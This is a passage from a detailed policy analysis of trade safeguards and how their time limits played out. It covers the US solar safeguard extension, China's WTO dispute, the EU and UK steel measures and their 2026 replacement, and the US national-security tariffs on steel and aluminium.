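Ending the exemption is harder to defend. Importers of two-sided panels paid no safeguard duty in early October 2020 and 20 per cent in November. The United States could reply that the duty on these panels was 30 per cent in 2018, so it was still lower than at the start.

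### Who asked for four more years, and who objected

Five producers applied for an extension in August 2021, in two groups that disagreed about imported cells. Suniva and Auxin Solar wanted up to four more years, with minimal cuts in the tariff and no change to the 2.5 GW quota. Hanwha Q CELLS, LG and Mission Solar, which assembled panels, asked for tariffs of 17, 16, 15 and 14 per cent in successive years. They also wanted a larger quota, because no American factory was then making the cells they needed and a tariff on imports would raise their costs.

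The ITC held a hearing by video on 3 November. The governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam opposed the extension, as did several Chinese manufacturers, SEIA and American energy companies such as NextEra. Canada's government took no position on the extension but wanted Canadian products exempted.

American law requires the same two findings for an extension as the treaty, but it also defines adjustment. An industry has adjusted if it can compete once the protection ends, or if it has moved its resources to other productive uses in an orderly way. Workers who lost their jobs must also have moved to other productive work in an orderly way.

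All five commissioners voted for the extension, according to a USITC news release (2021). They gave their reasons in the USITC's *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Cells* (2021).

### The evidence that the industry was adjusting

The evidence that the industry was adjusting came mainly from panel production. Hanwha had opened a $157 million panel factory in Georgia, and smaller ones had been opened by LG in Alabama and by the Chinese-owned company Jinko in Florida.

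| Panels | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American production capacity | 1.1 GW | 3.8 GW |
| American production | 0.47 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Share of capacity in use | 41.9% | 57.9% |
| Production workers | 1,097 | 2,583 |
| Imports | 4.9 GW | 18.9 GW |
| American producers' market share | 8.5% | 10.2% |

American production more than quadrupled, but the market almost quadrupled too, so producers' market share rose by less than two percentage points. It had been 14.2 per cent in 2019 and then fell.

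By 2020, only one company reported making cells, and none did in the first half of 2021. Neither company that had sought the original safeguard was still producing anything. SolarWorld had sold its Oregon plant to SunPower, which shut down the cell line and later sold the panel equipment. Suniva had emerged from bankruptcy in 2019 but had not restarted its factory.

The ITC still found evidence of adjustment in cell manufacturing. Suniva had spent money to keep its factory ready and said it could resume production before the end of 2022 if the safeguard continued. Three other companies had announced plans for cell factories. The ITC also noted that the tariff had given cell makers no effective protection, because imports had never filled the 2.5 GW tariff-free quota. They used 25 per cent of it in the first year, 93 per cent in the second and 84 per cent in the third.

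That explains why cell makers struggled, but it is weak evidence that they were adjusting. The ITC could rely on the panel factories because it treated cells and panels as one industry. If it had assessed cell makers separately, any finding that they were adjusting would have had to rest on plans for factories and the upkeep of an idle one.

SEIA argued that the industry was not adjusting. Most panel buyers who answered the ITC's questions had said that American producers had not taken steps such as introducing new products or improving quality and customer service. The ITC pointed to evidence that some producers had. It also stressed that the law requires evidence that an industry "is making" an adjustment, not that it "has made" one. It reasoned that an industry that had fully adjusted would no longer need protection.

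This follows the wording of the law, but it leaves opponents with little to argue. Evidence that an industry is still weak helps prove that it needs protection, and evidence that it has grown helps prove that it is adjusting. Opponents can win only by showing that the industry has barely tried to adjust or has already succeeded in doing so.

### The evidence that it still needed protection

Panel makers had lost money throughout the safeguard, and their investment and research spending had fallen. Despite the tariff, imported panels were cheaper than American ones in 59 of 64 quarterly price comparisons, up from 33 of 52 before the safeguard. Foreign producers that answered the ITC's questions expected to have 48.8 GW of unused panel capacity in 2021, more than twice the size of the American market in 2020. Opponents of the extension conceded at the hearing that imports would rise and prices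 would fall if the safeguard ended.

Opponents also argued that imports did little harm because they mostly went to large power plants, while American producers served homes. The ITC rejected this, finding that American producers sold more panels to power plants than to any other customer group, and that imports outsold them in every part of the market.

The Chinese export chamber said existing anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties would keep Chinese products out anyway. The ITC replied that China was still the second-largest foreign supplier of cells in 2020 and could quickly redirect exports from other markets.

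The ITC recommended the maximum extension of four years, reasoning that cell factories take longer to build than panel factories and that a long extension would send investors a clearer signal. It said the pandemic and the exemption for two-sided panels had kept the industry from adjusting further, so it proposed cutting the tariff by only a quarter of a percentage point a year. One commissioner, David Johanson, preferred cuts of a full percentage point a year.

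### Whether the extended measure was stricter

President Joe Biden extended the safeguard on 4 February 2022 through *Proclamation 10339* (Federal Register, 2022). He adopted the quarter-point tariff cuts the ITC had proposed but doubled the cell quota to 5 GW, a change the ITC had opposed. He also exempted two-sided panels.

Under the treaty, an extended measure must not be more restrictive than it was at the end of the first period. Biden's tariff started at 14.75 per cent, just below the 15 per cent in force when the first period ended. The larger quota also loosened the measure in practice, because imports had used 81.9 per cent of the old one by 15 November 2021 and at that pace would have slightly exceeded it by February. Two-sided panels were exempt both before and after the extension. The measure therefore met the requirement in all three respects when it began.

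The exemption for products with two-sided cells mattered more than the tariff cuts. These products made up most imports in the first half of 2021, and if that continued, the safeguard tariff applied to less than half of the trade. On a $1 million shipment of covered panels, the extra duty fell from $300,000 to $150,000 during the first period, but only from $147,500 to $140,000 during the extension.

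Katzmann's ruling probably lowered these later duties, even though the appeals court eventually overturned it. If the 18 per cent rate had still been in force, Biden could have started the extension at 17.75 per cent. Hanwha's group had asked for 17 per cent when the rate was 18. After the trade court's ruling, granting that request would have raised the tariff and broken the treaty.

Biden modified the extended measure in June 2024, reportedly to end the exemption for two-sided panels. This would have made the safeguard stricter than it was on 6 February 2022, when those panels were exempt. The United States could answer that the 2023 appeal ruling had upheld Trump's decision to impose an 18 per cent tariff on them, so a 14.25 per cent tariff was still lower than the one it had been entitled to collect. The treaty does not specify whether to compare an extension with the duties in force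 at the time or with those a court later finds lawful.

Biden, however, loosened the cell quota. International Trade Today (2024) reported that most of the industry's representatives had asked him to remove it or raise it to 20 GW. He raised it to 12.5 GW from 1 August 2024, as a notice from the US customs agency, CBP (2024), confirmed. Panel makers could import five times as many cells free of the tariff as in 2018, which helped them expand but gave cell makers less protection.

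### China's complaint

China requested WTO consultations (dispute DS562) on 14 August 2018, six months after the tariffs began. The panel reported on 2 September 2021, more than three years later and five months before the first period ended. It rejected all four of China's claims (Raja 2021, *WTO panel rules in favour of US in Chinese solar cell dispute*).

The WTO panel found no breach of the unforeseen-developments condition because China, which had the burden of proof, did not show that the ITC's findings were inadequate. The ITC's first report in 2017 did not identify the unforeseen developments behind the surge in imports. The US Trade Representative (USTR) asked for an explanation, which the ITC gave in a supplemental report on 27 December, four weeks before Trump imposed the safeguard. In USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2021), the United States argued that the two documents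 together made up the published report that the treaty requires.

China's claim about causation also failed. The ITC had considered other possible causes of the industry's decline, including the industry's own mistakes, cuts in government incentives, cheaper raw materials and competition from other sources of electricity. It explained why it thought these could not account for lost market share, closed factories and heavy losses. Ukraine had given no such explanation for its car duty. China's other claims, about procedure and the handling of information in the investigation, also failed.

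USTR's *WTO Panel Rejects China's Solar Safeguard Challenge* (2021) called this the first successful defence of a general safeguard before a WTO panel. IELP Blog's *Some Quick Reactions to the WTO Panel Report* (2021) said the ruling showed that the rules might be less restrictive than critics had believed. But the panel did not rule on Article 7.4. WTO Center's *United States — Safeguard Measure on Imports of Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Products* reports that China cited that article in its first request, although the request came ten months before the exemption for two-sided panels existed.

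China appealed in September 2021 to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case, so WTO members never adopted the panel's report. USTR's *Safeguard Measure on Imports of Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Products* still lists the dispute as pending. The appeal denied the United States a binding victory, but the safeguard would have continued either way.

### What remained after February 2026

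The safeguard tariff fell from 14 per cent to zero on 7 February 2026, though many imports still faced other duties. Under the treaty's waiting period, the United States cannot impose a new safeguard on the same products until February 2034.

The United States has charged anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on Chinese solar products since 2012 and added duties on products from Taiwan in 2015. The ITC voted to keep duties on both in 2026, according to pv magazine's *U.S. International Trade Commission extends tariffs on Chinese and Taiwanese solar imports* (2026). The United States also charged a tariff, 25 per cent in 2021, on Chinese cells and panels under section 301 of the Trade Act.

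A newer anti-dumping and anti-subsidy case covered imports from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Tandom, a trade-compliance catalogue, lists the ITC's injury investigation as complete and links it to an order imposing duties.

While these cases were under way, combined imports of cells and panels from Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam fell from 49 GW in 2024 to 16 GW in 2025, according to a 2026 ITC evaluation. Imports from Indonesia and Laos rose from 4 GW to 30 GW. This is the diversion that Bown described as a weakness of duties on selected countries. Total imports still fell, from 70 GW to 55 GW.

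The ITC's evaluation also shows that American capacity and production of both cells and panels rose in 2024 and 2025, as did employment and market share. The ITC withheld the figures to protect companies' confidential information. Panel makers' request for 20 GW of tariff-free cells suggests they expected to produce far more than the 2.2 GW they made in 2020. Cell production had resumed after falling to zero in early 2021.

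The safeguard was not the only cause of this growth. In 2022 Congress created tax credits for producing cells and panels in the United States. These credits could help explain why the industry's net income improved in both 2024 and 2025 while its operating results worsened.

Growth also does not show that the industry had adjusted as American law requires, meaning that it could compete once the safeguard ended. Average import prices fell from $337 to $186 per kilowatt between 2023 and 2025. The ITC asked producers whether they could compete without the safeguard, but it kept their answers confidential. Other duties still protect them, so the end of the safeguard did not fully test whether they can.

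## EU and UK steel, 2018–2026: what happened when eight years ran out

The European Union kept a safeguard on steel for almost the full eight years that the WTO treaty allows, from July 2018 to 30 June 2026. The next day it imposed a new restriction on the same kinds of steel, with duty-free quotas about half as large, a duty twice as high and no end date. The United Kingdom, which had inherited the safeguard when it left the EU, made a very similar change at the same time.

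India and the United States still had anti-dumping duties in place when their safeguards ended. The EU and the UK instead changed their underlying commitments to their trading partners, using a GATT procedure that is older than the time limits on safeguards and has no time limit itself.

### Eight years of quotas

The European Commission, which runs the EU's trade policy, imposed provisional quotas in July 2018, fearing that new American tariffs would divert steel to Europe. Definitive quotas replaced them on 2 February 2019, just inside the 200-day limit on provisional measures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/159* (2019) gave each of 26 categories of steel its own tariff-rate quota. Only imports above the quota paid the extra duty of 25 per cent. The Commission set the quotas to preserve traditional trade, so the measure was designed more to stop imports from growing than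 to reduce them.

The safeguard was due to end on 30 June 2021, just under three years after it began. The Commission extended it to 30 June 2024 and then to 30 June 2026, less than three weeks short of eight years from its start. For each extension, the Commission had to find that the industry still needed protection and was adjusting.

The EU loosened the measure only by enlarging the quotas, never by lowering the 25 per cent duty. The Commission originally planned to enlarge the quotas by 5 per cent a year but cut the rate to 3 per cent in 2019. It later raised the rate slightly, then reduced it to almost zero.

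| Period | Yearly increase in quotas |
|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | 5% planned, cut to 3% |
| 2021 | 3% |
| 2022 and 2023 | 4% |
| 2024 | 1% |
| 2025 | 0.1% |

At these rates, a quota of 1 million tonnes would have grown to about 1.2 million by the final year, leaving aside other adjustments. If the Commission had kept to 5 per cent throughout, the quota would have reached about 1.4 million. The last increase added 1,000 tonnes for every million. Like India's half-point duty cuts, it met the wording of the rule on progressive liberalization but made almost no difference to exporters.

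### Turkey's challenge

Turkey, a large steel exporter, requested WTO consultations with the EU on 13 March 2020 (dispute DS595). The panel gave the two governments its final report on 10 December 2021 and was due to publish it on 21 December. Turkey then asked the panel to suspend its work and renewed the request three times. In March 2022 the EU and Turkey agreed on an arbitration procedure to replace the missing Appellate Body, but neither used it for the steel case. The panel published its report on 29 April 2022, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2022*.

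*EU’s safeguard measure on steel products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) lists the findings claim by claim. The EU lost on two main points. It had identified developments that counted as unforeseen but had not shown that they caused the increase in imports, and it had not named the trade obligations that contributed to the increase. A similar fault ended the American steel tariffs in 2003.

The EU's other failure was that it did not properly establish a threat of serious injury. The treaty requires such a finding to be based on facts, and two central elements of the Commission's finding were not. European steelmakers had partly recovered in 2017, so the Commission had to explain why they were still on the verge of serious injury. It attributed much of the recovery to anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, an explanation the panel found flawed. The panel also concluded that a further rise in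 imports in 2018 would not automatically mean that serious injury was imminent.

Turkey lost several other claims. It had argued that the Commission had really imposed 26 separate safeguards and should have tested the conditions for each one. The panel rejected this and found no error in the Commission's conclusion that imports had increased.

The panel also rejected Turkey's claim that the EU had breached Article 7.4 by slowing the growth of the quotas. Cyprus Mail's *WTO backs some Turkish claims against EU steel import curbs* (2022) reported Turkey's complaint that the quotas were growing by less than the promised 5 per cent. A government can therefore announce one pace of loosening and later slow it, at least if it keeps loosening. No panel has ruled on a step as small as 0.1 per cent.

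### How the EU kept the measure

The United States and Ukraine ended their safeguards after losing at the WTO, while the EU rewrote its reasons for keeping its own. Turkey had asked the panel in the EU case to suggest that the EU revoke the measure, as an earlier panel had suggested to Ukraine. The panel declined and left the choice to the EU. The Commission called the ruling satisfactory overall.

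The two governments agreed that the EU would comply by 16 January 2023. Four days before the deadline, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/104* (2023), which added a new annex of reasoning to the 2019 regulation but left the quotas and the duty unchanged. The annex applied retroactively from 2 February 2019, the day the definitive measure began.

In the annex, the Commission tried to supply the missing explanation of how world events had increased European imports. It argued that steelmakers with too much capacity will sell abroad at low prices to cover at least some of their fixed costs, and that they prefer large markets with high prices, such as the EU. EU steel imports had grown by 71 per cent over the investigation period, while steel consumption had grown by 14 per cent. In 2018 the main exporting countries sold over 11 million tonnes less to other markets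 than the year before, but over 3 million tonnes more to the EU. The Commission also found that importers had undercut European prices in 17 product categories, by 1.2 to 23 per cent.

Some companies objected that the Commission could not rely on factors it had left out of its original decision. The Commission answered that, under that rule, a government faulted for inadequate reasoning could never correct it. This is a fair reading of how compliance works. A panel considers only the published reasons during a dispute, but a government that loses may publish better ones afterwards if the facts support them.

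The Commission used only information available when it imposed the measure. This stopped it from justifying the decision with hindsight, but also let it disregard later evidence against the measure. Companies pointed out that the American tariffs had changed since 2019, that European steelmakers had since done better or worse, and that energy prices had risen sharply. The Commission rejected these points as outside the scope of the exercise. It had also announced at the start that it intended to bring the measure into conformity, so it was never likely to conclude that the measure should end.

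Turkey waited almost three years between its first request and the new annex, which did not give it a larger quota. It could have asked a second panel to judge the added reasons, but that would have taken longer. Its experience suggests that a ruling against a government's reasoning does little to help exporters unless the government cannot fix that reasoning or fears retaliation.

### The British decision of 2021

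The UK began running its own trade policy in January 2021 and carried over the EU's steel safeguard for 19 product categories. It also set up the Trade Remedies Authority, which was meant to investigate such cases independently of ministers. In June 2021 the authority advised the government to keep the quotas on ten categories and end them on the other nine.

The UK government did not want to drop so many quotas at once, so it hurried through legislation to keep five of the nine for another year. In 2022 it kept those five for two more years. The trade secretary, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, told Parliament that this decision departed from the UK's obligations under the WTO treaty but that the national interest justified it.

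In the British case, the investigators advised against extending part of the measure, and ministers changed the law so that they could extend it anyway. The independent authority had told the public and Parliament clearly which quotas no longer met the conditions, but it could not end them. Governments rarely admit so openly that they are extending a measure against advice. In the American solar case, the investigators and the President agreed on an extension, and critics could only argue that both had been too generous.

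British ministers did not try to keep the safeguard beyond the eight-year cap, even though they had been willing to breach the conditions for extending it. One reason may be that the cap is a date, so a breach would have been obvious and no argument could have defended it. The UK also had another way to restrict steel imports. When the safeguard expired, it introduced quotas 60 per cent smaller, with a 50 per cent duty on imports above them.

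### The Commission's reason for a replacement

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (October 2025), the Commission acknowledged that the safeguard would legally expire after eight years, but argued that the overcapacity behind it "will not disappear on 1 July 2026". World steelmaking capacity exceeded demand by 602 million tonnes in 2024, about five times what the EU uses in a year, and the Commission expected the excess to reach 721 million tonnes by 2027.

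European steelmakers were also in poor condition after six years of protection. Since 2018 they had lost more than 30 million tonnes of capacity and around 30,000 jobs. In 2024 they used only 67 per cent of their remaining capacity.

Plant closures may be a sign that an industry is adjusting, since adjustment under the treaty includes moving resources elsewhere. The Commission treated the closures as damage and a reason for more protection. It regards steel as necessary for defence and the shift to cleaner energy, so it does not want the industry to shrink to whatever size it could sustain against imports.

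The Agreement on Safeguards is designed for industries that need temporary help to cope with a surge of imports. But when the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the safeguard's replacement in June 2026, they called overcapacity a structural problem unlikely to be resolved in the short or medium term, and wrote that any steel measure should therefore have a long-term perspective. On that view, a safeguard was the wrong kind of measure for the problem, so the eight-year cap did not end a useful one too early, and reaching the cap forced the EU to acknowledge the mismatch.

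### The replacement and its missing end date

The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384* (2026), admits 18,345,922 tonnes of steel a year free of the extra duty. The Commission calculated this figure by applying imports' 2013 share of the EU market, about 13 per cent, to the EU's steel consumption in 2024. It left out Russian and Belarusian steel, which the EU already bans. It chose 2013 because overcapacity began to affect European imports visibly in 2014.

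The choice of base years strongly affects the size of a quota. The Agreement on Safeguards calls for a quota based on the last three representative years of imports. The EU used 2022 to 2024 to divide the total among types of steel and to help set individual countries' shares. To set the total itself, it went back more than a decade, to a time when imports had a smaller share of the market.

The Commission puts the average cut in the quotas at 47 per cent. SMM's *Twin Barriers Force a Trade Reset* (2026), an analysis by a Shanghai metals-market firm, gives the old duty-free volume as 36.11 million tonnes, which would make the cut 49 per cent. Importers now pay a 50 per cent duty on steel beyond the quota, up from 25 per cent, on top of any anti-dumping duty. The duty on a €700,000 cargo outside the quota has risen from €175,000 to €350,000.

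| | Safeguard in its last year | Regulation 2026/1384 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-free volume | About 36 million tonnes | 18.35 million tonnes |
| Duty beyond the quota | 25% | 50% |
| Changes to the quotas | Yearly increases | Up or down, between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes in total |
| Injury investigation | Required at the start and for each extension | Not required |
| Review | Needed before each extension | Evaluation by June 2029, then every three years |
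| End date | 30 June 2026 | None |

The Commission can change the quotas without a new law, but the total must stay between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes. The upper limit is 13 per cent of the EU's consumption in 2018, when consumption was at its highest between 2013 and 2024. Even at that limit, the quotas would be more than a third smaller than they were under the safeguard. Before changing them, the Commission must consider demand, overcapacity, shortages and price increases for companies that use steel, among other things. Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can veto a change.

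Under a safeguard, the quotas had to grow, however slowly, and an extension could not make them smaller. The new law has no schedule for loosening the quotas, and the Commission may cut the total by a fifth. The Commission must also decide by the end of 2026 whether more types of steel need protection, and by June 2027 whether to propose covering goods that contain a lot of steel.

By 30 June 2029, and every three years after that, the Commission must evaluate whether the law is working and whether the circumstances that justified it still exist. Even if it finds that they do not, the law stays in force until the Commission acts and Parliament and the Council change it. The safeguard would have lapsed unless the Commission acted to keep it.

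Parliament and the Council strengthened some of the checks in the Commission's draft. They brought the first evaluation forward from 2031 to 2029 and required later ones every three years instead of every five. They also limited the Commission's power over the quotas to five-year terms, which renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under the draft, however, the Commission might propose to "amend or repeal" the law after an evaluation, while the final text mentions only amending it. The legal effect is small because the Commission can propose repeal at any time under its general powers, but the change suggests that lawmakers did not expect the restriction to end soon.

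### Renegotiating a promise under Article XXVIII

The EU had promised its WTO partners that most steel could enter tariff-free. A 50 per cent duty breaks that promise unless the EU changes that commitment, as GATT Article XXVIII allows. The United States used the same article to change its concession on women's hats in 1956, and several other emergency restrictions ended the same way before 1995.

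A member that wants to change a concession must negotiate with the country to which it first made the concession and with the main suppliers of the product. It must also consult other countries with a substantial interest in the trade. It may open negotiations in a window every three years, or at other times if it has reserved the right or the other members authorise it. It does not have to show that its industry is injured, that imports have risen or that the change is temporary.

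The member does have to offer compensation, usually better access for another product, because the negotiators should try to keep the general level of concessions between them no less favourable to trade than before. If the talks fail, the member may change the concession anyway. The countries affected then have six months to withdraw concessions of equivalent value, after giving 30 days' notice.

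Renegotiating a concession therefore differs from a safeguard mainly in what the government owes its trading partners. A government can avoid retaliation for three years if it takes a lawful safeguard after an absolute increase in imports, whereas one that renegotiates owes compensation from the first day but can keep the new restriction permanently.

### Where the talks stand

*Questions and Answers on Implementing the EU’s Steel Regulation* reports that the Commission had negotiated with more than twenty partners since October 2025, and that a significant number had provisionally agreed to their shares of the quota. Most of them have free-trade agreements with the EU. The Commission reserved half of the total quota, about 9.15 million tonnes, for countries with such agreements, which supply 80 per cent of the EU's steel imports, and opened the other half to all countries.

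The EU has mostly offered a larger share of a smaller quota. South Korea's own quota fell from around 2.58 million tonnes to 2.073 million, a cut of about 20 per cent, though Korean exporters can also compete for some of the shared quotas. Before the deal, Korea's industry minister had warned that the measure might violate the country's trade agreement with the EU and that Korea could retaliate, according to SteelOrbis' *South Korea reaches broad consensus with EU*.

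Other countries did worse. Japan's quota is half its recent average exports, as S&P Global reported in *Malaysia, Japan, Korea steel groups split on EU's new import quotas* (2026). Stanislav Zinchenko of GMK Center, a think tank in Kyiv, told S&P Global that Ukraine and Turkey received quotas 60 per cent below their 2025 sales. He blamed the 2022–2024 reference period, because the war had already cut Ukraine's exports by then. Countries without their own quota, such as China, Malaysia and Vietnam, compete for a shared quota that SMM puts at 0.95 million tonnes.

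The new law requires the Commission to take account of a candidate country in Ukraine's position. But *European Commission won't renegotiate quotas with Ukraine* (Haas, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission had no plans for new quota talks with Ukraine, even after Russian airstrikes had stopped production at all of the country's major steel plants.

The current division can last six months at most, because the Commission adopted it under an urgent procedure. In *New rules to protect EU steel industry*, the Commission promised to put the division to the member states again before the end of 2026. If the six months for retaliation run from 1 July, they end at about the same time. Countries that have not agreed can use both dates to press for more.

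By late November Japan and South Korea had already asked for larger flat steel quotas, and European steelmakers reportedly planned to oppose the requests (Silva, 2026, *Asian, North African exporters seek EU TRQ adjustments*). The talks were at an early stage, and it was unclear whether any compensation would come from enlarging the total quota or from cutting other exporters' quotas.

The quotas also raise costs for European companies that buy steel. Silva reported that hot-rolled coil in north-western Europe cost €790 a tonne on 20 November, €100 more than at the start of July. The quotas were one reason for the rise, and the EU's charge on the carbon emissions of imported goods was another, because it also pushed buyers towards European suppliers. Demand had hardly improved, so it probably explains little of the rise.

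### Whether the new measures are really safeguards

At the WTO's Committee on Safeguards on 26 October 2026, Japan raised concerns that the EU appeared to be maintaining restrictions equivalent to the safeguard that had just expired. Japan and Indonesia questioned whether this was consistent with the Agreement on Safeguards, and China and Australia objected to how restrictive the measure was. The EU replied that the measure was not a safeguard. Japan and South Korea made similar complaints about the UK's steel quotas and got the same answer, according to the WTO.

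The answer matters because a safeguard would plainly be unlawful. The EU has used up its eight years, and the waiting period bars a new safeguard on the same products until mid-2034.

Japan can point to the EU's own words. Parliament and the Council wrote that they needed to adopt a measure "replacing" the safeguard, and their reasons included the threat of serious injury that the Commission had found in 2019. In *Protecting EU steelmaking*, the Commission promises "the continuation of effective protection for the sector". The new measure restricts largely the same steel in the same way and for the same reason, and it took effect as soon as the safeguard ended.

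The EU can point to Article 11.1(c), under which the Agreement on Safeguards does not apply to measures taken under other GATT provisions, such as Article XXVIII. The drafters knowingly left Article XXVIII available in 1994, although governments had been using it since the 1950s to make emergency restrictions permanent. The law firm CMS accepts the distinction in *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity*, which describes the measure as autonomous and outside the Agreement.

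Neither side can settle the matter by what it calls the measure. In 2018 the Appellate Body held that an Indonesian steel duty was not a safeguard, although Indonesia itself had called it one. A safeguard, it reasoned, must suspend a GATT obligation or change a concession, and must do so to prevent or remedy serious injury from increased imports. Indonesia had made no promise about its tariff on that product, so it had nothing to suspend.

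The EU's purpose looks much like that of a safeguard. Its best defence is that it has changed its tariff commitment through the proper procedure, so the 50 per cent duty no longer departs from any obligation. The strength of that defence depends on whether the EU followed Article XXVIII correctly, including the rules on whom to consult and what to offer. The EU does not need every partner's consent, because the article lets a member go ahead without it.

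Japan's reading is more persuasive as a complaint about the spirit of the time limits. If a government can renegotiate a concession on the day a safeguard expires, the waiting period guarantees exporters nothing. But under Japan's reading, a government that had used a safeguard would have to wait up to eight years to renegotiate its steel tariff, while one that had never used a safeguard could do so whenever the procedure allowed. Nothing in Article XXVIII suggests such a penalty.

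### What the cap still achieved

The eight-year cap forced the EU to decide in public what to do next, but it did not reopen the European steel market. The Commission had twice extended the safeguard by its own regulation, consulting only a committee of member states. To replace it, the Commission had to propose a law that the elected European Parliament and the governments of the member states had to pass. They made significant changes to the draft, such as letting importers carry unused quota from one quarter to the next during the first year.

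The deadline also rushed the work. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it feared the safeguard would expire before the new law was ready. It consulted interested parties for one month in the summer of 2025 and received 373 replies to its questionnaire and 143 submissions to a wider call for evidence. Most came from companies in the European steel supply chain, and few came from abroad. The expiry date had been predictable since 2018, so the Commission could have started earlier.

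Exporters gained some bargaining power. During the safeguard, Turkey won a ruling but gained nothing from it. In the talks that followed, more than twenty countries could demand something in exchange for their agreement, and South Korea got a much smaller cut than average. But a country's gain depended on how much it could offer or threaten, not on how badly the measure hurt it, as Ukraine's quota shows.

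When the safeguard expired, exporters also lost its rules' protection against smaller quotas, and the EU was free to cut the quotas in half. It might have found a way to do so even without the eight-year cap, because other countries were closing their markets and some member states wanted tighter limits before 2026. But a government that expects to need protection for longer than the cap allows can use the expiry date as an occasion to ask for more protection.

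## US steel and aluminium tariffs since 2018: restrictions classed as national security

In March 2018 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, saying that imports of the two metals threatened national security. If these tariffs had been safeguards, they would have had to end by March 2026. They are still in force in December 2026, and the main rate on both metals is now 50 per cent.

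The United States avoided the time limits by relying on Article XXI of the GATT, an exception for national security. The EU also avoided them in 2026 by renegotiating its steel concession, but that procedure, unlike Article XXI, obliges a government to negotiate compensation.

### Eight years of rising tariffs

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports of a product if the Secretary of Commerce finds that they threaten to impair national security. The Commerce Department began investigating steel and aluminium imports in April 2017 and reported in January 2018. According to Raja (2022), in *Trade*, the department reasoned that the country needs steel for weapons and critical infrastructure, and can make enough in an emergency only if its commercial steelmakers are healthy. It found that imports, driven partly by global overcapacity, were weakening those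 steelmakers. It recommended tariffs or quotas large enough for steelmakers to use about 80 per cent of their capacity.

Trump exempted some allies, and Argentina, Brazil and South Korea got steel quotas instead of the tariff. President Joe Biden kept the tariffs. After returning to office, Trump ended the exemptions and raised the rates (Congressional Research Service, *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum*, 2026).

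| Date | Steel | Aluminium | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 25% | 10% | Tariffs begin |
| March 2025 | 25% | 25% | All country exemptions end |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | British metal pays 25% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 50% | Tariffs on metal products apply to their full value |

The tariffs also spread from basic metal to goods made from it. In August 2025 the Commerce Department added more than 400 product codes. Until April 2026 the tariff on most such goods applied only to their metal content. It now applies to their whole value, at a lower rate for many of them. For a $1,000 imported machine containing $300 of steel, the tariff under the earlier rule was 50 per cent of $300, or $150. If the machine is now in the 25 per cent category, the tariff is $250. The tariff is higher than before for any product in that category if metal makes up less than half its value.

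American steel imports fell by 21 per cent in 2025, to $25 billion, and aluminium imports by 5 per cent, to $18 billion. Some Canadian goods are now subject to a second tariff, under section 338 of another trade law. Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026) gives the example of a chest freezer, which was subject to only the steel duty until 29 October 2026 and to both duties from the next day. In *Mexico Steel Tariffs Seen Lasting 8+ Months*, Santos (2026) reported that an S&P Global analyst expected the steel tariffs to last at least eight more months.

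### No end date in American law or in Article XXI

Section 232 sets no maximum duration for import restrictions. Trump's 2018 proclamations required the Commerce Secretary to monitor imports and allowed for changing or ending the tariffs, but set no date for either.

The monitoring has so far supported keeping the tariffs. In the White House's April 2026 proclamation, *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, Trump reported the Secretary's advice that the duties were strengthening the American industries and addressing the threat to national security. Safeguard rules would require a government to end its measure once the industry had recovered, but here the industries' progress became part of the case for continuing the duties.

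Some of the lower rates, those on certain equipment made of steel or aluminium, expire after 31 December 2027 unless the President renews them. The 50 per cent rate has no end date, though he can change it.

Article XXI has no maximum duration either. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations (Jean Monnet Program, *Unit 7 Security Exceptions*, 2025). The United States relied on paragraph (b)(iii), which covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, an academic article, points out that Article XXI sets out when a government may act but does not define the measures it may take.

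The words "in time of" could still limit how long a measure lasts. The United States argued, in a summary published by USTR, that the words describe the action rather than the security interest. They could mean that a government may keep its restriction only while the emergency continues, or that it must impose the restriction during an emergency but may keep it afterwards. Even the stricter reading sets no end date, and an emergency such as a long war could outlast any safeguard.

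### Why trading partners called the tariffs safeguards

By mid-June 2018 China, the EU, India, Russia and Turkey had notified the Committee on Safeguards that they proposed to retaliate under Article 8. They treated the tariffs as safeguards because Article 8 allows an exporting country to retaliate within months, without first winning a case. In their view, the three-year delay did not apply because the United States had not carried out a safeguard investigation.

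Turkey put extra duties on 479 categories of American goods, including cars. When the United States challenged these duties, Turkey told the panel that the American tariffs were "safeguard measures in all but their name". According to the panel's report, WTO's *Turkey* (2023), Turkey argued that the tariffs broke American concessions and that their central purpose was to prevent or remedy serious injury to an industry. The Appellate Body had looked for these two features in the Indonesian steel case.

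The Commerce Department's findings gave Turkey good material. They covered rising imports, their share of the market, prices, mill closures, falling employment and financial distress, much as a safeguard investigation would. Turkey also cited a memorandum in which the US Secretary of Defense wrote that the findings did not affect his department's ability to get the steel and aluminium it needed. Military requirements came to about 3 per cent of American production of each metal. (The Secretary did agree that unfairly traded imports harmed national security.)

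The United States replied that it had never invoked Article XIX. In its view, the safeguard rules apply only after a government invokes that article by notifying a safeguard and offering to consult. When Turkey asked for consultations in April 2018, the United States refused, saying that it had acted under section 232 and not under section 201, its safeguard law.

The United States also thought it odd for an opponent to choose its legal justification. Article XIX lets a government depart from its concessions, so the United States regarded it as a defence that only the government using it could raise. USTR's *U.S. Oral Closing Statement* (2021) in China's case suggested that no complainant in any dispute had ever tried "to impose on a respondent its defense". China answered that the Agreement on Safeguards imposes obligations that a government cannot escape by not mentioning them.

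### The rulings of December 2022

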